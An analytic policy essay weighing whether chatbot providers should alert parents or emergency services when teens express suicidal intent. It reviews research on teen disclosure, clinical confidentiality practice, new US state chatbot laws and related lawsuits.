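Facebook offers the closest precedent for a technology company contacting emergency services itself. In 2017, it began using software to scan posts, comments and live videos for signs of suicidal intent. Reviewers checked what the software found, and a specialised team could ask local emergency services to visit the person. Facebook did not use the system in the European Union because of EU privacy law.

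Facebook reported more than 100 such visits in one month in 2017 and about 3,500 in the year to November 2018. With more than two billion users, that was fewer than two visits per million users per year. Chatbot providers could face far larger numbers. By OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, about 150,000 of the 100 million minors who use ChatGPT in a week would have conversations showing suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI called emergency services for 2% of them, it would make 3,000 calls a week and exceed Facebook's yearly total in under nine days. If 4% of those calls were mistakes, emergency responders would visit about 120 families a week unnecessarily.

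Nobody knows how many lives Facebook's programme saved. The company said that, for privacy reasons, it didn't learn what happened after the visits. Singer's *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role*, published in The New York Times in 2018, describes individual cases from police records. When a man in Rock Hill, South Carolina, was attempting suicide on a live video, a Facebook employee gave the police his phone's coordinates, and officers found him and took him to hospital. In another case, a woman told officers she wasn't suicidal, but they told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody.

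The first case strongly supports having the option. The danger was visible, the location was exact, and there were only minutes to act. A text conversation usually includes neither a picture nor coordinates, so a chatbot provider will more often be like the officers who visited the woman and couldn't tell whether she was hiding her intentions or the alert was wrong.

### The harm a police visit can do

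A police visit can be harmful even if the alert was correct. Officers may handcuff a teen in front of her siblings or take her to an emergency department, where she may wait for hours before anyone examines her. The Washington Post found 178 cases in the United States between 2019 and 2021 in which police shot and killed the people they had been called to help. That is a small share of all such calls, and few of the dead were probably minors. The risk varies between families, and a provider that sees only text can't tell who is armed, who is home or how the local police treat people in crisis.

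Some crisis services have concluded that calling emergency services without a person's consent does more harm than good for the people they serve. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people in North America, calls emergency services only if the caller agrees. Its callers may talk more openly as a result, but it accepts that it will sometimes take no further action when a person is about to die. Few chatbot providers would want to defend that policy for a 14-year-old.

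A provider can reduce the danger by choosing whom it calls. In many parts of the United States, a crisis line can send a mobile team that includes a mental health worker, though these teams often take longer to arrive than the police. A teen who has already begun a suicide attempt needs whoever can get there first. If she is planning an attempt for the weekend, there is time for a mobile team, and usually time to try reaching her parents again.

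When a provider calls emergency services, it should tell the dispatcher exactly what it knows. "A 15-year-old wrote 20 minutes ago that she has taken pills, and we believe she is at home" helps responders prepare. A report of a "suicidal person" at an address could lead them to expect a weapon. The provider could also keep the conversation open, as a crisis counsellor would, and tell the teen that help is on its way and who is coming, so that a knock at the door doesn't surprise her.

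## Privacy, trust and safety at home

Alerting a parent can get a teen help the same night, but it also reveals something she chose to tell a chatbot and not her parents. Whether alerts make teens safer depends on what parents do next and on whether teens keep writing honestly once they know alerts exist.

### The case for restraint

A 16-year-old who expects her mother to get a text message may keep her suicidal thoughts to herself, and then the chatbot won't ask whether she is safe or give her a crisis line. Alerts could also keep teens from speaking up even when what they had to say would never have triggered one. A girl who sometimes wishes she were dead may say nothing because she doesn't know what would trigger an alert.

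The parent who receives an alert may also be the source of the danger. Suppose a girl wants to die because her stepfather abuses her, and her account is linked to his. The alert doesn't mention the abuse, but he learns from it that she has been confiding in a chatbot, and he can question her or take her phone away. When a teen is at risk from another person, the criteria that Mock and colleagues developed require a chatbot to check for immediate danger and suggest a feasible way to get protection. That advice is of little use if the provider then alerts the person she needs protection from.

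An alert to parents can expose a secret that it doesn't mention. A father who reads that his son may be at risk of suicide will ask why, and the answer may be that the son is gay and afraid to say so. In *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents*, a study of whether gay and bisexual teenage boys would join trials of HIV-prevention drugs, one participant wrote, "The first word about LGBTQ youth and I'd most likely be disowned."

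Teens also have a stronger claim to decide for themselves as they get older. Gibson (2024), in *Adolescent Preference for Confidentiality*, told Vermont legislators that teens need increasing autonomy, become better able to give informed consent, and should have the chance to take responsibility for their health. A 17-year-old who already sees a therapist may have good reasons to tell her parents next week instead of tonight, while a 13-year-old usually can't arrange care without a parent's help.

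Some specialists in child development would therefore involve others only in a crisis. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters. The parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide as high risk and wanted to hear about a wide range of topics, including sex, drugs and bullying. The experts looked for repeated references to self-harm and preferred to escalate only in a crisis, alongside safeguards aimed at the young person. The study had too few participants to show how common either view is.

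### The case for telling parents early

Unlike a chatbot, a company reviewer or a crisis counsellor, a parent can lock away anything dangerous, sleep in the same room as their child and phone a clinic in the morning. Teens also usually depend on their parents to find treatment, drive them there and pay for it. But parents often don't know that their child needs help. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 35 to 43% of young people with a history of self-injury or suicidal thoughts had never told a parent.

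The same researchers surveyed 217 American parents who had just received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's messages, searches and social media. For 32%, the alert was the first they had heard of any such risk. About 70% opened it within five minutes. The parents largely responded as a clinician would hope. Most told their child that they loved them and tried to find out more, and 76% asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Nearly half limited the time their child spent alone, and about a third secured potentially lethal items in the home. Few punished their child or ignored the problem.

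About 62% of parents also said the alert had improved their relationship with their child overall, and 35% saw no change. But around a quarter thought their child now trusted them less. Nearly a third had restricted their child's phone, and just under 10% had cut back their child's time with friends. A teen could easily take either restriction as punishment for being suicidal.

The survey is the best evidence on what parents do with an alert, but it probably makes alerts look better than they are. The researchers didn't ask the children. They also excluded parents whom the alert hadn't worried at all, so the results omit many of the families who received a false alarm. The parents had chosen to pay for monitoring, and more than half had been suicidal themselves, which may have made them more understanding than most. Parents might also find a chatbot alert less welcome because it reveals that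 their teen was seeking comfort from a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) found that parents mostly accept teens using chatbots for information or fun, but not for emotional support.

The strongest argument for telling parents early is that a death can't be undone. A teenager who feels betrayed may be furious for months and still forgive her parents, but if she dies before they learn of the danger, they never get the chance to help her. Most parents are not abusive, so a rule designed for abusive homes could withhold help from the many teenagers whose parents would respond well.

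The fact that death is irreversible doesn't settle whether to send alerts early, because a teen who stops confiding in anyone for fear of an alert can die too. Her death would be harder to trace to the alert system than a death after the system failed to send an alert. The argument for early alerts therefore depends on how many teens would stop confiding because of them.

### What teens say they would do, and what they do

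In a randomised trial, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues played 562 Californian high school students a recording of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in the third. A promise of either kind raised the share of students willing to discuss sensitive topics, such as mental health, from 39% to 46.5%.

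The students were also more willing to return to a doctor who promised confidentiality. With a complete promise, 72% would have gone back, compared with 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions and 53% when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality. Explaining the exceptions appeared to work better than saying nothing, but each group had fewer than 200 students, so chance could explain the gap between 53% and 62%.

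All of these figures describe what students said they would do after hearing an imaginary appointment. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), an older survey of 1,295 students in Massachusetts, also reports what students said they would do: 25% said they would forgo care in some situations if their parents might find out. A teen who would avoid a doctor over a question about contraception might still ask for help when she is suicidal, or she might find it harder to ask.

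In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, Fox, Bettis and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 about their past disclosures. All had been in mental health treatment and had injured themselves or been suicidal. The most common reason for not telling a therapist was fear that the therapist would tell a parent. Between 17 and 36%, depending on the behaviour, hadn't told a mental health provider even when asked directly. Still, teens were more likely to disclose if asked.

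Nearly half the teens had had a therapist tell their parents without permission or force them to tell their parents themselves. Those who had experienced only this kind of disclosure were the most likely to hide or lie about self-harm afterwards. They often reported worse relationships with their parents and stronger urges to hurt themselves. Teens whose therapists had only ever told their parents with permission, or helped the teens tell them, mostly reported no harm to these relationships, and many said they had become more open in therapy.

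This suggests that how a parent finds out matters as much as whether they do. However, therapists probably override a teen's wishes most often when the danger is greatest or the family is already in conflict, so some of the harm may have other causes. The teens were also reporting events from memory, and about 95% of those who gave their sex at birth were female.

Fear of disclosure doesn't always keep teenagers silent. In a separate analysis of the same survey, *Disclosure of Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Sexual and Gender Identities* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) found that 77% of sexual and gender minority teens feared a therapist would tell their parents, compared with 69% of other teens. Yet the two groups reported similar rates of disclosure to friends and parents, and similar honesty with therapists. In *Help-seeking before and after episodes of self-harm*, only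 5% of pupils in England who had harmed themselves mentioned their parents when they could comment in their own words. Some of these pupils were afraid of their parents, but others wanted to spare them. One told a doctor that she was over it, because the truth would have hurt her family too much.

Of these studies, only *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) measured actual disclosure under different rules. According to Fox and colleagues' summary, teens in a research project were 7% less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts if the consent form warned that someone might have to tell their parents or other professionals. The 7% could be a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If 20 in 100 teens would otherwise disclose, the first would leave about 19 and the second 13.

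Research on chatbots hasn't yet measured this effect. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares what parents and teens write about AI companions on Reddit. Emotional support was the benefit teens mentioned most, while both groups discussed privacy less than any other risk. The teens who did raise it worried that companies would train models on what they disclosed, that their chats might become public, and that a chatbot used like a therapist has no duty of confidentiality. If most teens rarely think about who might read their chats, alerts may at first discourage few of them from confiding in a chatbot. That could change quickly at a school once students hear that a classmate's parent received an alert.

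OpenAI could measure the effect directly by explaining alerts more prominently to a random half of newly linked teens and comparing how often the two groups mention self-harm over the following months. Fewer mentions in the better-informed group would be evidence that teens were keeping quiet, since random assignment should make the groups equally distressed at the start.

### Students who know they are monitored

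Monitoring by schools offers some evidence of whether teenagers hold back when adults may be watching. In a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 48% of American high school students whose schools monitored their online activity said they didn't share their true thoughts because they might be monitored, down from 58% a year earlier. In 2022, 78% also said they were more careful about what they searched for. These are self-reports with no comparison group, and they don't distinguish students who stopped joking about a teacher from those who stopped writing about suicide.

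Students with learning differences were more likely to say they held back (about 60%, compared with 45% of other students). Thirteen percent of all students, and 29% of LGBTQ+ students, said that monitoring had outed them or an LGBTQ+ student they knew. These figures show that the fear of being outed has some basis, but they don't show how many students were outed, because several may have been describing the same case.

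Students nonetheless accepted the purpose of monitoring. Two thirds were comfortable with it being used to identify someone in a mental health crisis, and only 29% thought it unfair for schools to monitor the devices they provide. They were more concerned about who would review their activity. While 68% were comfortable with a school counsellor being involved, only 35% were comfortable with staff of the monitoring company being involved. OpenAI's alerts also rely on company reviewers.

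School monitoring may discourage students from speaking openly more than a chatbot's alerts would, because schools also use it to punish them. At schools with monitoring, 78% of teachers said it had flagged students for breaking school rules, whereas ChatGPT doesn't report swearing or cheating to parents. But students expect more privacy in a chat on their own phone than in a school essay, so an alert about the chat may feel like a greater betrayal.

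Whether alerts help teens overall depends heavily on how many teens stay silent because of them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 1,000 teens would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if there were no alerts. Suppose also that the chatbot's reply alone would help one in ten of them, and that one in ten is in enough danger to warrant an alert. If alerts keep 7% of these teens silent, the reply helps seven fewer teens and the provider sends 93 alerts. About one alert in 13 then has to help for the teens as a group to be no worse off. If alerts keep 48% silent, the reply helps 48 fewer teens and the provider sends 52 alerts, nearly all of which would have to help.

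The calculation undervalues alerts by counting all help equally, even though alerts concern the teens most likely to die. It also leaves out the harm some alerts cause. Still, it suggests that alerts are easy to justify if they deter few teens from talking and hard to justify if they deter half.

### How clinicians handle the conflict

Clinicians face the same problem, and their compromise is to promise confidentiality but explain at the start that they may have to tell someone if the patient is in serious danger. *Confidential Health Care for Adolescents* (2004), a position paper of the Society for Adolescent Medicine, describes confidential care as a tradition grounded in ethics, clinical practice and research. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in treating minors, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make teens more willing to disclose sensitive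 topics, but it also cites a study in which most teens had never had such a conversation with their mental health provider.

Clinicians also disagree about how serious the danger must be before they tell parents. Fox and colleagues describe a 2002 survey in which psychologists who treat children rated it "somewhat ethical" to tell parents about one episode of suicidal thoughts from several months earlier. They considered it ethical in almost all circumstances if the thoughts had occurred daily for a year. Many clinicians would therefore tell a parent well before an attempt was imminent, so clinical practice doesn't clearly support alerting parents only in a crisis.

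A young patient's maturity affects how much weight her wishes get. In England, clinicians use the Gillick competence test, named after a 1985 House of Lords decision about contraception. A child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. If she does, the clinician will usually respect her wish for confidentiality, after encouraging her to tell her parents herself. Competence depends on the decision, so a 14-year-old might understand counselling well enough to consent to it but be too distressed to judge whether she is safe alone tonight. Clinicians may override even a competent patient's wish for confidentiality if her life is at risk.

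When a clinician decides to inform a parent, good practice is to tell the young person first. The clinician can explain why, ask how the parent is likely to react, and let the young person choose whether to tell the parent themselves. Fox and colleagues recommend this approach particularly at moderate risk, when there is time to agree on what to share.

### What a company can borrow from a clinic

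A chatbot provider can explain the limits of privacy to a teen, and tell her before it tells her parents, without having met her. Judging her maturity is much harder. A clinician can watch how she responds to questions and usually knows her age, while a provider may have only her writing and an estimate of her age. An articulate 13-year-old can sound older than a 17-year-old who types in fragments.

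A chatbot provider hasn't met the parents, and it doesn't see what happens after it sends them a message. A clinician may have noticed that a girl goes quiet when her father enters the room, and can speak to her alone. The clinician can also bring the family together, correct a parent who reacts badly, and arrange another appointment.

A teen who has used a chatbot for months may have told it far more about her home than she would tell a therapist in a first appointment. If she has written repeatedly that her father hits her, the provider has a reason not to alert him, and a new therapist might not know of it. To use that information, the reviewer must read more than the flagged message, which further reduces her privacy. Teens also exaggerate when they are angry, and "my mum will kill me" is rarely evidence of abuse. The chatbot could ask whether it is safe for her parents to know, and the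 reviewer could take her answer into account.

### Designs that protect trust

The simplest improvement is to tell teens about alerts when they link an account, and again when a conversation turns to self-harm. The chatbot could say that it doesn't show parents what their teen writes, but that the company may contact them if the teen seems to be in serious danger. *Adolescents' Experiences of Participating in Sensitive Research*, a review of interview studies, found that a full explanation of procedures made it easier for teens to disclose. Some teens will still stop confiding in the chatbot once warned, as the consent-form study suggests. But a provider that doesn't mention alerts in order to keep teens talking is relying on them not to understand the product, and may lose their trust altogether after the first alert.

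Warning a teen just before sending an alert, as ChatGPT already does with adults, would be closer to what a good therapist does. But it delays the alert and gives her a chance to leave the house or hide what she was planning to use. Warning her first is therefore more suitable when she is thinking about harming herself next month. If she intends to do so tonight, the provider should send the alert at once and tell her that it has done so.

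The main weakness of letting a teen choose an adult other than a parent for the provider to contact is that the provider can't easily check who that adult is. A 14-year-old might name an adult boyfriend who is exploiting her, and he would then learn when she was most vulnerable. An aunt two hours away may be trustworthy but can't lock up dangerous items or sit with her that night. Requiring parents to approve the choice would let an abusive parent veto it, but without that requirement, loving parents may be the last to know that their child is suicidal. One reasonable compromise is to let the teen add a school counsellor or relative whose identity the provider verifies, and to contact that adult instead of the parent only when there are signs that the parent is unsafe.

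OpenAI's alerts share only the reason for concern, which keeps the details of a teen's life private but gives the parent little information for judging the danger. The parents interviewed by Yu and colleagues wanted summaries of risky interactions and guidance on talking with their child afterward. Vidhya Ramalingam, who heads the violence-prevention company Moonshot and advised OpenAI, has said a notification should come with "a route to more context".

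Most of what a parent needs to learn from an alert, such as when the conversation took place and how urgent it was, isn't what teens care about keeping private. A father doesn't need to know that his son wrote about another boy. The alert could also advise parents not to demand to see the chats or take away the phone as punishment. But it can't stop them from doing either, so even a carefully limited alert can lead to a parent finding out everything the teen wanted to keep private.

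### Safety ahead of privacy and freedom

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, wrote that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens. For adults, he argued that conversations with AI deserve as much protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. He acknowledged that the principles conflict and that not everyone would agree with how OpenAI was resolving them. In July 2026, OpenAI repeated that it puts teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", while saying that its notifications respect teens' privacy.

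In practice, OpenAI gives privacy more weight than Altman's post suggests. He wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a minor who was having suicidal ideation, which taken literally includes a passing wish to be dead. The alerts it introduced two weeks later had a higher threshold, and a teen can avoid them by not linking their account to a parent's.

Some critics think this leaves too much to families. Kate O'Loughlin, head of the children's media company SuperAwesome, told Axios that platforms tend to leave monitoring children entirely to parents. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* also described a case in which ChatGPT did not report a danger that a human therapist would have had to report. The case involved a 29-year-old, but the concern is at least as strong for minors. At the time, OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the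 police because of privacy concerns.

Critics of OpenAI's ranking object that it treats privacy as something a teen can trade for safety. Experts who favour escalating only in a crisis, and doctors who defend confidential care, see privacy as partly a means to safety, because it gets teens to talk. Altman's comparison with doctors supports their view more than he may have intended, since doctors offer confidentiality to teenagers too.

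OpenAI can accept this objection and still put safety first. The company should then alert a parent when that is likely to protect the teen, and someone else when it isn't. If a reviewer reads that a 16-year-old is suicidal and terrified of her father, the reviewer would have to find another adult who can reach her instead of alerting him.

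## What the law requires and when

In the United States, a chatbot provider's clearest legal duty to a suicidal teen is to show them a crisis line. California will require more from July 2027, but a provider will often still be able to choose between alerting a parent and connecting the teen to a crisis line. Courts have not yet decided whether a provider must do more once its system has detected the danger.

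### Crisis referrals in New York and California

New York's companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) prohibits a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone in California unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The chatbot must refer users who express suicidal ideation or self-harm to a crisis service. This rule is the same for adults and minors, sets no deadline for the referral, and doesn't require the provider to tell a parent.

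New York requires providers to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when they detect either. Self-harm includes non-suicidal self-injury, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Parents have no right to be told under this law either.

Both laws therefore set a low threshold for intervening and require only the mildest intervention. Neither distinguishes passive ideation from a plan or specifies when a provider should do more.

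The New York and California laws are less clear about which chatbots they cover. New York's definition covers only systems that remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general chatbot could argue that the law doesn't apply. California's definition covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with a few exceptions such as customer service bots. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

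New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation. In California, an injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT named a hotline in only 23% of the replies that warranted a crisis resource. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke either law, because some of those prompts may have concerned problems other than self-harm, and a company could argue that it had a reasonable protocol that sometimes failed.

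### Adam's Law

California's governor signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the bill. Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to companies that let minors use their companion chatbots. A company must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong note that the proposed state rules on age checks would not accept a self-declared age, so asking for a birth date would no longer be enough.

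The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full, keeps the crisis referral and adds a second trigger. If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent, if the accounts are linked, as soon as practicable and unless this risks serious harm to the child
- give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar crisis line

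A company that offers the direct connection doesn't have to alert anyone before a child is hurt, although Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies would have to alert parents.

The word "imminent" also leaves a gap. A 15-year-old who plans to kill herself in a few days is in serious danger, but a company could argue that the threat isn't yet imminent. OpenAI already alerts parents to serious self-harm concerns, which is probably a lower threshold than the law's.

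The law would change how OpenAI treats the teen, though. A company that alerts a parent must tell the child it is doing so. It must also explain to children with linked accounts, in language they can understand, that it might alert a parent. ChatGPT therefore couldn't safely let a 16-year-old believe that her parents won't find out.

Under a separate rule, if a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself "based on" her conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it can and hasn't already done so. This duty applies even without a linked account. "Based on" could mean either that the company learned of the harm from the conversations or that the conversations led to it. On the first reading, a company could have to notify parents within days if their child uploaded photographs like those Adam Raine uploaded in March 2025, provided that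 a court treated what an automated system recognised as something the company knew.

This second rule has no exception for a dangerous parent. A company that rightly avoided alerting a girl's abusive father before she hurt herself might have to notify a parent afterwards. It could notify her mother instead, but that helps only if the mother is safe and reachable.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm because a company broke the main safety rules can sue for damages. According to summaries published by CalMatters (2026), earlier versions would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have allowed punitive damages. The summary of the final law includes neither provision.

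### New York's twelve-hour rule

New York's governor signed a second chatbot law on 28 October 2026, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot, because its definition includes any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language. A company may not give minors features that encourage or facilitate suicide or self-harm, or that urge them to keep their chats secret or avoid seeking help. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000.

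New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) could make it harder to detect risk that builds over time, because it bars features that use information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters if the minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The ban has benefits, since a companion chatbot that remembers a lonely teen's secrets can use them to keep her talking. But OpenAI's safety summaries also carry such information from one chat to the next, so the ban may prevent ChatGPT from using them with minors in New York.

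California's Adam's Law turns off conversational memory for minors by default, but it doesn't treat information needed for the child's safety as memory. New York's law has no such exception. A company might argue that New York's ban covers only what the chatbot does in the conversation, not a separate detector that sends cases to a human reviewer. New York's attorney general can also issue regulations under the law, which could permit memory for safety purposes.

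Another clause bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what she wrote. Asking a teen about suicide after she says her family would be better off without her should count as a direct response, but checking on her the next day might not. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the prohibitions are broadly worded and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends.

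### Other states and Congress

By June 2026, eleven states had passed chatbot laws and Hawaii was about to, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). All twelve laws include both controls related to expressions of self-harm and extra protections for minors.

Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is more specific than most about detection. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists a duty to use reasonable methods to identify suicidal ideation and self-harm, including eating disorders, and to refer users to crisis resources. Connecticut focuses on the product itself. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* describes a ban on giving minors a companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. DLA Piper (2026) warned that the restriction may amount to a ban on chatbots for under-18s,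 because developers struggle to rule out particular outputs.

The table compares the laws that say most about what a provider must do when it detects risk.

| Law | Trigger | Required response | Deadline | Must a parent be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Detected ideation or self-harm | Crisis referral | On detection | No |
| California SB 243 | User expresses ideation or self-harm | Crisis referral | None stated | No |
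| Washington HB 2225 | User expresses ideation or self-harm | Crisis referral | None stated | No |
| Adam's Law, before harm | Company determines a credible, imminent threat | Parent alert or direct crisis-line access | Alert as soon as practicable | Only if the company chooses this option |
| Adam's Law, after harm | Company knows of a death or serious self-harm | Notify a parent and keep the records | As soon as practicable | Yes, if practicable |

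A California bill that would have required a pause in the conversation during a crisis had stalled by late August, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026).

Congress is considering several competing proposals. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and make it a crime to offer chatbots that encourage minors to kill themselves. As introduced, it didn't require companies to alert parents. By late August, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, the House had passed the KIDS Act, and the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act had cleared a Senate committee. The tracker doesn't include the GUARD Act among the federal bills that had advanced.

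The Senate package would require companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Such accounts could give many more companies a parent to contact. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to the government imposing one arrangement on all households, including those where a parent is part of the problem a teen wants to discuss.

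The two chambers also disagree about liability. Senators want a legal duty of reasonable care to prevent harm to minors on social media, but the House version leaves it out. Any bill that doesn't pass both chambers before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Rules outside the United States

Rules elsewhere mostly concern what a chatbot may show a minor. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must keep them from seeing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but it wasn't written for private conversations with a chatbot. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 restrict minors' access to chatbots that can produce self-harm content. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities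 due to a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

These rules could make a company liable for a harmful reply, but they don't cover when it should alert a parent. EU privacy law also restricts the use of health information, including signs that someone is suicidal. A company may use this information to protect the life of a person who can't consent, but that exception fits an emergency call better than routine scanning of every teen's messages.

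### What therapists and counsellors must do

People who want chatbot companies to act on detected risk often compare the companies with therapists. The best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him, and no one warned Tarasoff or her family before he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person.

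The duty to warn under *Tarasoff* concerns danger to others. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. A California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to self-harm, partly because of the importance of confidentiality. But it recognised that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is suicidal may be liable for failing to take reasonable preventive steps. A therapist therefore has to respond competently, which may include telling the family.

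Two later cases are closer to a chatbot company's situation. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional. It feared that such a duty would discourage people from offering counselling.

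In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who learn of a student's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent a suicide, which could include warning a parent. Classmates had told school counsellors that 13-year-old Nicole Eisel was talking about killing herself. The counsellors asked her about it, she denied it, and they didn't tell her father.

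None of these duties automatically applies to a chatbot company. American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, and the exceptions depend on a special relationship, such as the one between therapist and patient or school and student. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot hasn't agreed to treat anyone and has no professional licence.

A family could argue that months of intimate conversation create a similar relationship, especially if the company has detected the danger and knows the user's age. *Eisel* supports them because the court gave weight to the student's youth and to how small a burden a warning would have been. The company could cite *Nally* and point out that, unlike a school counsellor who knows her students, it has never met its hundreds of millions of users. The comparison with *Eisel* is strongest when a human reviewer has read a teen's messages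 and concluded that she is in danger, because the number of other users then matters much less.

Laws on reporting child abuse don't require chatbot providers to report a minor's suicidal thoughts alone. California requires people in listed professions, such as teachers, doctors and therapists, to report suspected abuse by phone immediately and in writing within 36 hours. Chatbot providers aren't on the list, and suicidal thoughts alone aren't evidence of abuse. Some states, including Texas, require anyone who has reason to believe a child is being abused to report it. A human reviewer in one of these states who reads that a girl's stepfather abuses her might have to report him, even though no law requires the reviewer to tell anyone that she is suicidal.

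### What the lawsuits could decide

The Raines are suing OpenAI over alleged product defects, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They want the court to order the company to automatically end conversations about self-harm methods and to notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal ideation. That threshold would be far lower than the one in the law named after their son.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argues that he broke its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also invokes Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. That defence is weaker for a chatbot than for a social network because the company's own system writes the replies. But the flags concern what Adam wrote, so OpenAI could still argue that Section 230 protects it from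 claims that it failed to monitor a user's messages.

The parents could win without establishing a new duty to rescue. If a jury finds that ChatGPT's replies made the danger worse, OpenAI could be liable for a defective product even if it had no obligation to contact them. The flags would help show that the company could have foreseen the harm. A verdict on that basis wouldn't establish that a provider must alert anyone when its chatbot's replies haven't made the danger worse.

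*Garcia v. Character Technologies* also left the question open. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and let most of the claims proceed, including negligence and product liability. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the company should have acted on signs of danger.

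States can sue for penalties and changes to a product without having to prove what caused a particular death, which is the hardest issue in families' cases. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026. New Mexico's case against Meta, which led to a court order in August 2026, began with allegations that Facebook and Instagram exposed children to sexual exploitation. That order binds Meta, but it came from a trial court, so it doesn't set a precedent that chatbot companies elsewhere have to follow.

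### Why detecting risk can create liability

The 377 flags on Adam Raine's messages are among his parents' strongest evidence. If OpenAI had never scored his messages, his parents would still have the chats, but they couldn't show that the company's own system had repeatedly flagged them. A lawyer advising a smaller provider might conclude that it is legally safer not to monitor messages for self-harm.

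Parent alerts carry a similar risk. American courts can hold someone liable for carelessly performing a protective task they took on voluntarily, particularly if others relied on it. A mother who links her account to her daughter's may watch the girl less closely because she expects an alert. If the alert never comes, she has a claim that she couldn't make against a company that never offered alerts.

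Adam's Law may strengthen companies' incentive to avoid reviewing conversations closely, because its most demanding duties begin when a company "determines" or "knows" something. If a company has people review its flags and identifies 1,000 children in imminent danger, but takes neither of the required steps in time for 50 of them, it could face up to $250,000 in penalties for negligence. A company that never reviews a conversation might argue that it didn't violate the law because it made no such determination. A company that alerts a parent must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, but the text doesn't clearly require this of a company that only offers a crisis line.

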